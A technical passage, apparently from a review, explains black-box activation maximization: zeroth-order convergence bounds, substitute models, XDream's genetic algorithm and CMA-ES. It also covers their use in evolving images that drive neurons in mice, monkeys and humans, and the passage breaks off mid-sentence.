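Nesterov and Duchi et al. prove bounds for minimizing convex functions, which have no valleys other than the lowest one. The equivalent for maximization is a score with no lesser peaks. The table gives the error after k steps, leaving out constants. Each step uses one random direction and two queries, and "noisy" means each step queries a random sample of the function.

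| Source | Assumptions | Error after k steps | Steps compared with a gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | Convex, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate | d/k | d times as many |
| Nesterov, accelerated method | The same | d²/k² | d times as many as accelerated gradient descent |
| Nesterov | Convex and noisy | d/√k | d² times as many |
| Duchi and colleagues | Convex and noisy, with the same sample for both queries | √d/√k | d times as many |

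An error of √d/√k means d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy, because the error falls only with the square root of k. The main term of the bound in Duchi and colleagues is 2RG√d/√k, where R is the radius of the region searched and G limits the typical size of the gradient. They also prove that no method that works from such pairs of scores can improve on this rate by more than a constant or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor. A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on dimension in general, so the practical options are a smaller search space or a score with special structure.

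Neural networks break these assumptions. Rectifiers put kinks in the score, where the gradient jumps. For functions with kinks, Nesterov's bound for finite differences rises from d to d² times as many steps, though Duchi and colleagues use a slightly more complicated estimator to get rates similar to those for their smooth case. More seriously, a unit's activation has many peaks. Nesterov's results for non-convex functions guarantee only that the search will approach a point where the gradient is zero, which could be a minor peak or a flat region where the unit is off. The bounds indicate how the query count grows with dimension, but they can't predict how many queries a particular unit will take.

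### Fitting a substitute to recorded responses

A researcher can query the target in advance instead of estimating one gradient after another. The researcher records the target's responses to a large set of inputs, then trains a differentiable network, the substitute, to predict them. Gradient ascent on the substitute needs no further queries. Finally, the researcher presents the resulting input to the target and checks whether it produces a strong activation.

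Neuroscientists have developed this approach furthest. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a deep network model of the primate visual system to synthesize images for chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing. Showing the animals these images raised activity at the targeted sites above its naturally occurring levels. They also pushed whole populations of V4 sites toward chosen patterns of activity, controlling the sites more independently than earlier methods allowed, although they call the method "not yet perfect".

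Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each, while a microscope recorded over 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained a network with three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate readout for each one. The network also accounted for the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its predictions reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed.

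They then ran gradient ascent from random noise for 150 neurons per mouse, blurring the image after each step. Over the following days, they showed the optimized images to the same neurons, 20 times each, after matching brightness and contrast across images. For comparison, they showed the best image according to a linear model of each neuron. In one mouse, they also tested the best Gabor pattern, a patch of blurred stripes that textbooks describe as the preferred stimulus in this area, and the best of 5,000 new photographs. They showed each photograph both whole and masked to the region that the optimized image occupied.

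| Comparison image | Neurons that responded more to the optimized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's best image | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Best photograph, whole | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

In every comparison, the measured responses of real neurons were stronger for the optimized images. These images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, which a search restricted to Gabor patterns could not have found. But two design choices favored these images. Walker and Sinz selected neurons that their models predicted reasonably well, giving priority to those for which the deep network most outperformed the linear model. They also chose the "best" photograph by the substitute's prediction, without showing all 5,000 to the mouse, so another photograph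 may have activated the real neuron more strongly.

One set of recordings was enough for thousands of neurons, whereas estimating gradients would have required separate queries for each neuron once its search moved away from the others. A later study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used the same loop of recording, fitting and retesting to investigate which changes to an image leave a neuron's response the same.

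### Why an optimum can be wrong

The substitute's prediction is s(x) = f(x) + e(x), where f is the real response and e is the error. Ascent on s raises the sum, whether the increase comes from the response or the error. Suppose 1,000 candidate images all produce a real response of 10, and the substitute's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 13.2, but the target's real response to that image will still be 10. Searching more candidates widens this gap, because it gives more chances of a large error.

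Gradient ascent can also go wrong because accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes. An error of 0.01 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, which is too small to notice in a test of accuracy, but its slope reaches 10 and can easily outweigh the slope of the real response. The recordings also cover only the inputs the researcher showed, so as ascent moves away from natural photographs, it enters regions where no data constrain the prediction.

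Walker and Sinz reduced such errors by training four networks from different random starting weights and averaging their gradients. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging halves their typical size, but it doesn't reduce errors the networks share, such as those caused by a gap in the recordings. The predicted and measured responses to the optimized images had an average correlation of 0.68, so the substitute was informative but far from exact. Another safeguard is to add the measured responses to the training data, refit the network and repeat. Walker and Sinz completed the loop once and suggest further passes with images close to the optimum.

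### NeuroVolve: predicted and measured responses

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to human brain scans from eight people. Each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs during functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The substitute model predicts a brain region's response from an embedding, a list of 12,288 numbers that a pretrained vision-language model computes from an image. Gradient ascent adjusts the embedding, and a diffusion model turns the result into a picture. The search never backpropagates through the diffusion model, so each step takes less computation than in methods that do.

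A picture generated from an embedding may not produce the high response predicted for that embedding. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the finished pictures with a second network, which predicts responses from a different model's description of the image. They trained both networks on the same people's scans, so this check can expose errors peculiar to the first network but may miss errors that come from the data.

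For six visual regions, the only evidence about responses to the new images comes from predictions, which Chen and colleagues didn't test in a scanner. Images for an area known to respond to faces became more face-like, and those for an area that responds to places came to show buildings and landscapes. The second network predicted stronger responses to the generated images than to the best photographs for most people and regions.

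They did run a scanner experiment for the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. They chose 65 neutral photographs, with predicted responses near zero, and started two searches from each, one to raise the amygdala's response and one to lower it. For comparison, they took the 65 photographs with the highest predictions and the 65 with the lowest from a pool of 72,000. Six new participants then viewed all 325 images twice. The generated "high" images, mostly faces with strong expressions, produced significantly stronger amygdala responses than the neutral photographs. The generated "low" images, mostly buildings and vehicles, produced a weaker average response than the neutral ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

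The search raised the real response from its starting point, but the "high" images did not significantly outperform the best photographs from a large collection (p = 0.870). Six participants are too few to rule out a small advantage. The photographs with the lowest predictions reduced the response significantly, unlike the generated "low" images.

The scans also showed an effect that the search had not aimed for: several middle stages of the visual system, including V4, responded more to generated images than to photographs in both the "high" and "low" sets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated images' bright colors and textures may be responsible. They acknowledge that their search may exploit the substitute's prediction errors on unfamiliar images, and they propose training it on more data from each individual to make it more reliable.

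## Evolving images through a generator

A genetic algorithm can improve candidates without estimating a slope. It keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by mixing and altering those that scored well, and repeats. XDream applies this method to the codes of an image generator. Its name is short for "Extending DeepDream with real-time evolution for activation maximization", and DeepDream is a well-known visualization program that needs gradients.

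### The XDream procedure

XDream has three replaceable parts: a generator that draws the images, a target that scores them, and an optimizer that proposes new codes. The default generator, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their gradient method in 2016, draws 256 × 256-pixel color images. It was trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations of the 4,096 neurons in fc6, a late layer of CaffeNet, so each number in a code corresponds to one of those neurons.

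The settings in these steps are the defaults from *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, the 2019 preprint on XDream.

1. Draw 20 random codes.
2. Run each code through the generator to get an image.
3. Show each image to the target and record its score.
4. Convert the 20 scores into probabilities of becoming a parent, using the formula below.
5. Make 20 new codes. For each one, draw two parents according to these probabilities, then copy a random half of the numbers from one parent and the rest from the other. The two parents may be the same code.
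6. In each new code, pick half of the numbers at random and add a small random amount to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.
7. Replace the old codes with the new ones and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 generations, or 10,000 images.

In step 4, a code with score yᵢ gets the weight

wᵢ = exp[s (yᵢ − y_min) / SD(y)],

where y_min is the lowest score in the generation, SD(y) is the standard deviation of the scores, and s, the selectivity, is 2. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities.

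Suppose a generation has only four codes, with scores of 10, 12, 14 and 20. The standard deviation is 3.74, and the weights are about 1, 2.9, 8.5 and 210. The best code has a 94% chance of being drawn each time, and the second best has a 4% chance. With s = 0.5, the best code's chance would fall to 49%, and with s = 0 all four would be equally likely.

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same settings therefore work for logits in the tens and firing rates in the hundreds. If all 20 images get the same score, for instance because the unit is off for all of them, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. The program then has to give all the codes equal probability until mutation produces an image that turns the unit on.

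This version carries no code unchanged into the next generation, so a good image can disappear. Saving every code with its score is therefore sensible. Xiao and Kreiman report the best image of the last generation as the result of a run.

Xiao and Kreiman's published software runs on PyTorch or Caffe, two neural network libraries, and includes a demonstration on AlexNet. To connect a different target, a user mainly has to rewrite the function that returns the scores. For recordings from neurons, their version of this function reads the responses from a file saved during the experiment.

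### Tests on network units

Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on artificial networks because they could compare its images with far more photographs than any animal could view. For the "goldfish" output of CaffeNet, the evolved image produced an activation of 72.42, more than twice the 30.67 produced by the best of 10,000 random photographs. Its relative activation was 1.79 (72.42/40.55).

They then ran the search on 100 units in each of four layers (early, middle, late and output) of seven networks. Five of these were larger and more recent than CaffeNet: two versions of ResNet-v2, with 152 and 269 layers, and three networks from the Inception family. In 26 of the 28 layers, the evolved images scored significantly higher than the best of 10,000 random photographs, and higher than the best photograph in all of ImageNet. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2.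 These results are for whole layers, and for some individual units the evolved images still scored below the best photograph.

CaffeNet might be an unusually easy target, since the generator learned from CaffeNet's activations. The results on the other architectures suggest that the method doesn't depend on this match. The seventh network, PlacesCNN, has CaffeNet's architecture but learned from photographs of scenes instead of objects. XDream's images beat the best ImageNet photograph in all four PlacesCNN layers, even though the generator had learned from ImageNet. A generator trained on scenes worked about as well as the original on both CaffeNet and PlacesCNN.

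However, all seven targets were convolutional networks trained on photographs, and such networks tend to develop similar internal features. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* suggests that these generators may suit the task unusually well because they are built from the same kind of features. If so, the activation might be a fairly simple function of the code, close to linear over short distances. Tests with an unrelated generator, such as the CPPNs of the 2014 fooling images, would help test this explanation.

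A high relative activation means that the search beat the photographs, but the image it found may still be far from the best possible one. To test how close the search comes, Xiao and Kreiman built artificial targets whose best image they knew. One target scored each image by how closely it matched a chosen picture, such as a painting or a photograph of Neptune. Within 10,000 images, XDream found a blurry but recognizable version of the picture. Another target responded to a pattern in the center of the image and was suppressed by the same pattern in a surrounding ring. The evolved images had the pattern only in the center, at about the right size.

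These targets are easier to optimize than most real units. A score based on distance rises steadily as the image approaches the chosen picture, so it can guide the search from any starting point. But a unit deep in a network may barely respond until several features appear together.

### How much the starting images and generator matter

When Xiao and Kreiman repeated searches from ten different random populations of starting codes, the final activation typically changed by less than 10%. The resulting images differed in detail but had similar colors and shapes.

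Two such images may be separate peaks or two points on one ridge. To find out, Xiao and Kreiman moved in a straight line through the space of codes from one image to the other and measured the activation along the way. The images in between still produced higher activation than most ImageNet photographs. But in the late and output layers of CaffeNet, the activation at the midpoint was lower than at either end. Separate peaks would produce this dip, but so would a curved ridge, because a straight line between two of its points leaves the ridge.

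They also tried starting from ImageNet photographs, using the 20 with the highest activations, 20 from the middle of the ranking, or the 20 with the lowest. To turn a photograph into a code, they either adjusted a code until the generator's image matched the photograph, or ran the photograph through CaffeNet and used its fc6 activations.

In an early layer, the choice of photographs had no significant effect. In later layers, the best photographs gave higher final scores. Xiao and Kreiman call this improvement slight, and it was for codes matched to the photographs' pixels. But for codes taken from fc6, their regression implies that relative activation in the output layer ended about 0.7 higher from the best photographs than from the worst. This large difference means that 10,000 images are often too few for a search from a poor start to reach the highest activation available.

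Random codes are a reasonable default starting point, because few researchers will know the best 20 of 1.4 million photographs before they begin, and photographs from the middle of the ranking worked no better than random codes. A researcher who already has strongly activating images, perhaps from an earlier run, should consider starting from those.

The choice of generator mattered more. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* compares a search over raw pixels with searches using eight generators, each trained to reconstruct images from a different layer of CaffeNet. Generators based on the middle and later layers mostly performed about equally well, and better than those based on early layers. The pixel search did poorly for most targets, but it worked as well as the generators for units in conv2, an early layer. A conv2 unit receives input from only a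 small patch of the image and responds to simple patterns, so an effective image is much easier to find.

A generator used for this purpose also has to draw things that are not in its training photographs. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study of visual cortex with the same generator, argues that this generator is more expressive than an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator is trained only to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, while this one was also trained to reconstruct photographs from their fc6 activations. Codes far from those of any photograph can produce arbitrary combinations of contours, spots, colors and textures that don't resemble an object. The images are less realistic as a result, but the search can find patterns that have no name.

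### Genetic algorithm or gradient estimate

Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate a gradient from pairs of scores. One was a finite-difference method using random directions. The other was natural evolution strategies (NES), which also adjusts the size of its perturbations, σ, during the search. Giving each of the 4,096 numbers its own σ made NES much worse, presumably because the scores contained too little information to set so many values.

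They ran all three on units that always gave the same response to an image, and again on units with simulated noise. To simulate noise, they drew each response from a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random spike counts, with the unit's activation as its average. They scaled the activations so that a good photograph produced about 20 spikes. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so a response to that photograph would typically vary by 4 or 5 spikes. The table shows which methods found the strongest images.

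| Target layer | Best without noise | Best with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet conv2 (early) | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm |
| CaffeNet conv4 (middle) | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm |
| CaffeNet fc6 (late) | Finite differences and NES | Genetic algorithm |
| CaffeNet fc8 (output) | Finite differences and NES | Genetic algorithm and NES |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 output | Finite differences and NES | Genetic algorithm and NES |

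The 2019 preprint had found the three methods about equal in the early and middle layers without noise, but the 2020 comparison supersedes it.

Noise hurt finite differences most, and the method often failed to find a good image. The genetic algorithm compares images across a whole population, where scores usually differ more than they do between the two images in a finite-difference pair. If one mediocre image gets a lucky score, its descendants will probably score lower and leave fewer offspring.

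Even so, noise lowered the genetic algorithm's results. In CaffeNet's output layer, the algorithm's images were no longer significantly better than the best of 10,000 random photographs. They were still significantly better in the other layers, and in conv4 and fc6 they also beat the best photograph in ImageNet. When the noise was so strong that a good photograph produced only 5 spikes, XDream's images beat every ImageNet photograph for around half of the units in each layer tested except the output layer.

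These results favor a gradient estimate for the class scores of a deterministic network, and the genetic algorithm for recordings from neurons. The genetic algorithm also tolerated poor settings. In the preprint, changing the share of numbers taken from each parent had little effect, so mixing parents isn't essential. Extreme selectivity was only mildly harmful. The search failed when a setting removed either selection or mutation, for example with a population of one or a mutation size of zero.

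### Evolved images for neurons in monkeys

Connor and colleagues had used genetic algorithms to find shapes that activate neurons in macaques, but their searches varied a limited set of properties, such as curvature and orientation. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replaced these shapes with images from the generator. They recorded from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies and other complex objects.

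A monkey earned drops of water or juice by looking at a small spot on a screen while images appeared for 100 milliseconds each, with short blanks in between. Each image's score was the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the background rate. The first 40 images were blurry gray textures. A session lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking at the spot.

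The settings differed from those for network units.

| Setting | Network units | Monkey neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Images per generation | 20 | 40 |
| Codes kept unchanged | None | Best 10 |
| Selectivity s | 2 | 0.5 |
| Numbers from each parent | 50% and 50% | 75% and 25% |
| Numbers mutated | 50% | 25% |
| Standard deviation of a mutation | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Generations | 500 | Up to 250 |

The overall size of a mutation is nearly the same in both versions, because the monkey version changes fewer numbers by larger amounts. The two versions differ mainly in selection. When responses are noisy, lower selectivity keeps one lucky score from dominating the next generation. Keeping the best ten codes protects good images. The monkey sees those images again in the next generation, so an image that scored well by chance must score well again to survive.

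Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments at IT sites in six monkeys. Some electrodes recorded several neurons at once, and some sites were used in more than one experiment, so 46 is not the number of neurons. In 45 of the experiments, the response to the evolving images rose significantly over the session. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Responses to a set of reference images, shown among the evolving ones, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so a general increase in the neurons' activity can't explain the rise.

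In each experiment, Ponce and colleagues compared the strongest response to an evolved image with the strongest response to a natural one. The evolved image produced a significantly stronger response in 24 experiments and the natural image in one. The difference was not significant in the other 21. The reference images were also a weaker baseline than the one for network units. The monkeys saw as many reference images as evolved ones, but the experimenters repeated the reference images from much smaller sets, which had 108 images for some sites and 2,550 for others. Thousands of different photographs might have included some that produced stronger responses.

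The evidence is more detailed for one neuron, Ri-10. Two days after evolving images for it, Ponce and colleagues tested it with 2,550 natural images and the best evolved image from each of 210 generations, showing each image at least ten times. Images from later generations produced stronger responses than those from earlier ones. Five of the ten natural images with the strongest responses showed a monkey's head and torso. The evolved images showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller round pink or brown area with several dark spots. Searches on different days produced similar images, always with the object in the left half, the side this part of the brain responds to.

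None of the evolved images looked lifelike, and some showed nothing a person could name. One site repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, and another produced a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a lighter area below. A site that responded to places produced straight edges and corners. At the site where natural images evoked the stronger response, by about four spikes per second, the most effective photographs showed a caretaker in a protective mask and gown. The evolved images for that site somewhat resembled this person.

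*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) gives one reason why the evolved images are hard to name. Most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to pictures that people see as having little in common. A single neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It may respond to a feature these pictures share, and an evolved image can contain that feature without showing any of the objects.

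Some images contained the same patch just right of center, whatever the target was, and it appeared in simulated searches too. Ponce and colleagues identified it as an artifact of the generator. They could recognize it because they had images from many different targets, which is a good reason to compare an evolved image with a few others before interpreting it.

To check the method against known answers, the researchers ran six experiments at four sites in the primary visual cortex of a seventh monkey, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. They measured each site's preferred angles separately with striped patterns. In the part of the evolved image that the site responded to, the angles had an average correlation of 0.59 with those preferences, compared with 0.01 after shuffling.

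The evolved images also helped to predict responses to new photographs. Ponce and colleagues ranked a large collection of photographs by how similar their fc6 activations were to those of an evolved image, then showed the monkeys photographs from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Photographs from the top produced stronger responses than the other two groups, but weaker responses than the evolved images.

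One experiment compared evolution with gradient ascent on substitute models of the neurons, at two sites in one monkey. The substitutes were linear fits to fc6 activations, based on responses to natural images recorded while the evolution was running. In the same neurons, the evolved images produced significantly stronger responses than the images optimized on the substitutes. The substitutes had predicted responses to ordinary photographs reasonably well, but they underestimated responses to the evolved images and overestimated responses to the images optimized on them, as one would expect if gradient ascent had exploited their errors. Two sites and a simple linear model are not enough to rank the two methods in general, and a substitute trained on more data might have done better.

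A search can also target many neurons at once. In three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues scored each image by the average response of all the sites (up to 32) on an implanted array. Responses rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites in the three animals. This made it plausible that the same loop could work with coarser measurements of brain activity that don't require surgery.

### MindPilot: a diffusion model and EEG

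In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the combined electrical activity of large numbers of neurons through electrodes on the scalp. They changed all three parts of the loop.

The score now measures how closely the EEG response to an image matches a target response, rather than how strong the response is. A program extracts a list of features from the EEG and computes its cosine similarity to a target list, taken from the response to some other image. The search therefore looks for an image that puts the brain into a chosen state, and activation maximization in the strict sense would need a different score.

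The generator is SDXL-Lightning, a fast diffusion model. Diffusion models usually work from a text prompt, but an add-on called IP-Adapter lets this one work from an image embedding, here 1,024 numbers that CLIP computes from a picture. The program creates new candidates by mixing the embeddings of two high-scoring images. It also keeps the parents and adds some unused pictures from a database for variety.

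The optimizer combines evolution with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of a new embedding from the scores of similar ones. The optimizer uses this model's gradient to move each embedding toward a higher predicted score before the diffusion model generates the image. This is meant to require far fewer images than XDream, because people can't view 10,000 images in one sitting at several seconds each.

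Most of MindPilot's results come from a simulated brain. Li and colleagues trained networks to predict EEG from images, using recordings from ten people who each viewed more than 16,000 pictures, and ran the search on these predictions. The predicted and real responses had an average correlation of at most 0.34. Noise in the recordings limits how high this correlation can go, and a low estimate of that limit was 0.39. Averaged over the ten simulated people, similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step, with more than half of the gain coming in the first step, which reached 0.74. As with any substitute for real recordings, the search may have exploited the predictor's errors.

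In a control experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the EEG score was guiding the search by measuring how similar the final images were to the picture behind the target EEG. Without access to that picture, the search reached a similarity of 0.71 with EEG guidance and 0.57 with random guidance. It reached 0.78 when it could use the picture directly. MindPilot had a small advantage over two standard black-box optimizers, one of them CMA-ES. With 200 images, its two versions scored 0.538 and 0.534, compared with 0.524 and 0.523 for the optimizers, but with five images they were no better.

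Ten real people also took part. In the first task, each person memorized a picture for a minute and then viewed a series of images for five seconds each, while their EEG guided the choice of the next ones. They rated how similar each image was to the remembered picture. These ratings rose over ten steps and correlated with the EEG score. But the correlation covers only six people. Li and colleagues excluded the other four for poor recordings and have no record of a numerical threshold for doing so. They describe no human sessions with random feedback, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the EEG guidance.

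In the second task, participants rated how happy or sad each image made them feel, from 0 to 1. The search used these ratings, not EEG, to choose images, and looked for ones with higher ratings. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps.

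## Choosing the search algorithm and its settings

Experiments on neurons commonly used genetic algorithms until Wang and Ponce (2022) compared XDream's genetic algorithm with other optimizers in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*. They kept the image generator and replaced only the optimizer, which proposes new codes for the generator. With the same number of images, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) reached about 1.7 times the genetic algorithm's activation in network units and about 1.4 times in monkey neurons.

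### How CMA-ES works

CMA-ES describes the region it is searching with a Gaussian distribution over possible codes. The mean m is the center of the distribution, and the step size σ is its overall spread. The covariance matrix C, which is d × d for a code of d numbers, sets its shape. C starts as the identity matrix, which makes the distribution equally wide in every direction. When the distribution is stretched in some directions, the search takes longer steps in those directions.

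Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the standard algorithm for finding a minimum. To find a maximum, each generation goes as follows.

1. Draw λ codes, xₖ = m + σyₖ, where yₖ is a random vector with mean zero and covariance C.
2. Score the codes and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better half, m ← Σ wᵢxᵢ, where x₁ is the best code. The weights are proportional to ln[(λ + 1)/2] − ln i and add up to 1.
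4. Adjust the step size. The program keeps a running total of the mean's recent moves, called the evolution path. If the moves mostly point the same way, the path is longer than random moves would make it, and σ rises. If they cancel out, the path is shorter and σ falls.
5. Adjust the covariance toward the steps that led to good codes.

In its simplest form, step 5 is

C ← (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ,

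where c is a learning rate and yᵢyᵢᵀ is a matrix with variance only along yᵢ. The full algorithm adds a similar term for the evolution path. It also gives negative weights to the worse half of the codes, which narrows the cloud in their directions.

For example, take the earlier unit with activation max(0, 2a − b), and start at (1, 0) with σ = 0.5 and a round cloud. Suppose the four random vectors are (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The candidates are (1.5, 0), (1, −0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with activations of 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The best two get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the mean moves to (1.4, −0.1), where the activation is 2.9, up from 2. With c = 0.1, the simple update changes the variance from 1 to 0.98 along a and 0.92 along b. The cloud is now slightly longer along a than along b, which affects the unit less.

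Only the ranking enters these calculations, so a single enormous score can't dominate a generation as it can in XDream's selection formula.

### Full, Cholesky and diagonal versions

For a code of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix C has 16.8 million entries. The program needs the matrix's square root to draw new codes and the inverse of that root to measure the evolution path. The full version computes both with an eigendecomposition, which takes time proportional to the cube of the code's length. Because C changes slowly, Hansen recommends repeating the decomposition only occasionally. With 40 codes per generation, his formula gives about once every 20 generations.

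The Cholesky version stores a triangular matrix that serves as the square root, together with its inverse, and updates both directly. This avoids the decomposition, but the program still handles d × d matrices.

The diagonal version stores one variance for each of the 4,096 numbers in the code, so the computation grows in proportion to d. *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) describes this version, under the name separable CMA-ES, as a modification for problems with too many dimensions for the full matrix. The diagonal version can stretch the cloud along individual code numbers but not along combinations of them.

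### Tests on network units

Wang and Ponce began by testing 12 optimizers from the Nevergrad library with default settings. They targeted units in five layers of AlexNet and five layers of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Each search could use 3,000 images. They divided each result by the highest activation that any of the optimizers had reached for the same unit. A score of 1 therefore means the best image found in the benchmark, unlike a relative activation of 1, which means the best photograph.

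CMA-ES averaged 0.699 and its diagonal version 0.677. No other optimizer did better than 0.352. Random search, which draws codes from a fixed Gaussian and keeps the best, reached 0.139, and particle swarm optimization did slightly worse at 0.133. A rescaled version of CMA-ES reached only 0.159, so a poor choice of scale can apparently cancel most of the algorithm's advantage.

To simulate noisy neurons, Wang and Ponce replaced each activation r with

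max[0, (1 + αε)r],

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They used α = 0 for no noise, 0.2 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. With α = 0.2, a response of 20 spikes has a standard deviation of 4, close to the 4.5 of the Poisson noise that Xiao and Kreiman used. But Poisson noise becomes relatively smaller as the response grows. At 100 spikes, its standard deviation is 10, compared with 20 here, so this benchmark is harsher on a search that is succeeding.

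The 12-optimizer benchmark recorded scores with the noise included, which can overstate how strongly an image activates a unit. In a second benchmark, Wang and Ponce recorded noise-free activations instead. They compared the three versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm on ten units in each of seven AlexNet layers. Each optimizer had 1,050 runs, with five per unit at each noise level, and each run had 75 generations of 40 images. The table also includes SphereCMA, an optimizer they designed after analyzing these results. Figures for each noise level are averages over the seven layers.

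| Optimizer | No noise | Low noise | High noise | All runs | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.370 | 0.341 | 0.289 | 0.333 | 16.6 |
| Full CMA-ES | 0.724 | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.547 | 97.0 |
| Cholesky CMA-ES | 0.726 | 0.518 | 0.424 | 0.556 | 42.4 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.700 | 0.556 | 0.434 | 0.563 | 6.6 |
| SphereCMA, exponential decay | 0.860 | 0.527 | 0.400 | 0.596 | 25.4 |
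| SphereCMA, inverse decay | 0.739 | 0.506 | 0.392 | 0.546 | 25.9 |

Noise lowered every score and narrowed the gap between CMA-ES and the genetic algorithm, but even with high noise the three versions of CMA-ES averaged nearly one and a half times the genetic algorithm's score. The overall averages of the three versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

The best version depended on the layer. Without noise, the diagonal version scored higher than the full one in conv2, an early layer (0.823 vs. 0.770), but lower in the output layer (0.600 vs. 0.733). Wang and Ponce suggest that an early unit responds to few directions in the space of codes, so a rough fit to the shape of the score is enough. A unit in a late layer responds to many combinations of code numbers, which a diagonal matrix can't represent.

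The comparison may overstate the genetic algorithm's weakness. Wang and Ponce took its settings from the monkey experiments of Ponce and colleagues, which ran for up to 250 generations, but stopped their own runs after 75. They had also tuned the starting step size and update schedule of the Cholesky version of CMA-ES. The benchmark is strong evidence that CMA-ES improves faster within 3,000 images, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after 10,000.

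### Tests on monkey neurons

Wang and Ponce then compared the Cholesky version with the genetic algorithm in two monkeys, with electrodes in the primary visual cortex, V4 and IT cortex. They mixed the images from the two searches within each session, so a drifting electrode or a tired animal would affect both searches about equally.

Wang and Ponce excluded two of the 14 experiments because neither search significantly raised the neuron's firing. For the other 12, they divided each result by the highest generation average that CMA-ES reached for that neuron. The final generation averaged 0.908 for CMA-ES and 0.628 for the genetic algorithm, a significant difference (p = 0.00003). The exclusions are unlikely to have caused this difference, since an experiment was excluded only when both searches failed.

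Averaging a whole generation reduces the effect of a single lucky response on the comparison. But it also favors a search whose images have become similar over one still trying varied images, some of which will be poor. The difference between the best images might therefore be smaller than 44%.

### Why it works although the covariance barely changes

Wang and Ponce tested whether CMA-ES succeeds by learning the right shape for its cloud, as its name suggests. They compared the cloud's variance in its widest and narrowest directions at the end of each run. The cloud was still almost perfectly round in the Cholesky and full versions, where the widest direction had 0.02% and 0.3% more variance than the narrowest. In the diagonal version, it had 12% more.

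CMA-ES barely adapts its covariance matrix in this search because its learning rates are so small. In 4,096 dimensions, the symmetric matrix contains about 8.4 million independent numbers, and the search has only 3,000 scores to learn them from. To avoid fitting chance patterns, the default rates shrink in proportion to 1/d², where d is the number of dimensions. With 40 codes per generation, Hansen's formulas give the newest generation a weight of about one in a million, so all 75 generations together change the matrix by roughly 0.01%. Learning a new matrix at that rate would take close to a million generations.

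When CMA-ES samples codes from an isotropic Gaussian, the mean moves by σ Σ wᵢuᵢ, where the uᵢ are independent random directions. This step is a gradient estimate like those made from pairs of scores, but it weights each direction by its code's rank in the whole generation. CMA-ES therefore can't avoid the inaccuracy of such estimates in 4,096 dimensions by learning a better covariance. Two properties of the generator make the problem easier than one would expect with that many dimensions.

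Most directions in the space of codes hardly change the image. Wang and Ponce ranked the directions by how much the image changes for a given distance moved. The image changes dramatically along the highest-ranked directions but barely changes along the thousandth over the range they tried. They say about 500 directions are enough for a search. If only 500 matter, the cosine between a gradient estimate from 20 pairs of queries and the true gradient rises from 0.07 to about 0.20. Movement in the other directions does little harm because neither the image nor the activation changes much.

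The searches moved further in directions that had a larger effect on the image. Among the top 800 directions, the average distance moved correlated with the logarithm of a direction's effect at 0.74 for network units, but at only 0.32 in 264 earlier experiments on monkeys. Simulated searches guided by noise from the same starting images gave correlations of 0.20 to 0.22, so much of the monkey result may come from where the searches began.

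The generator also helps the search because multiplying a code by a constant mainly changes the image's contrast. The image's content depends on the code's direction, so the angle between two codes is a better predictor of how different their images look than the distance between them. As codes get longer during the search, steps of the same length turn them through smaller angles, so the images change a lot at first and less later.

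If two codes are drawn independently from a round cloud, the angle θ between them satisfies

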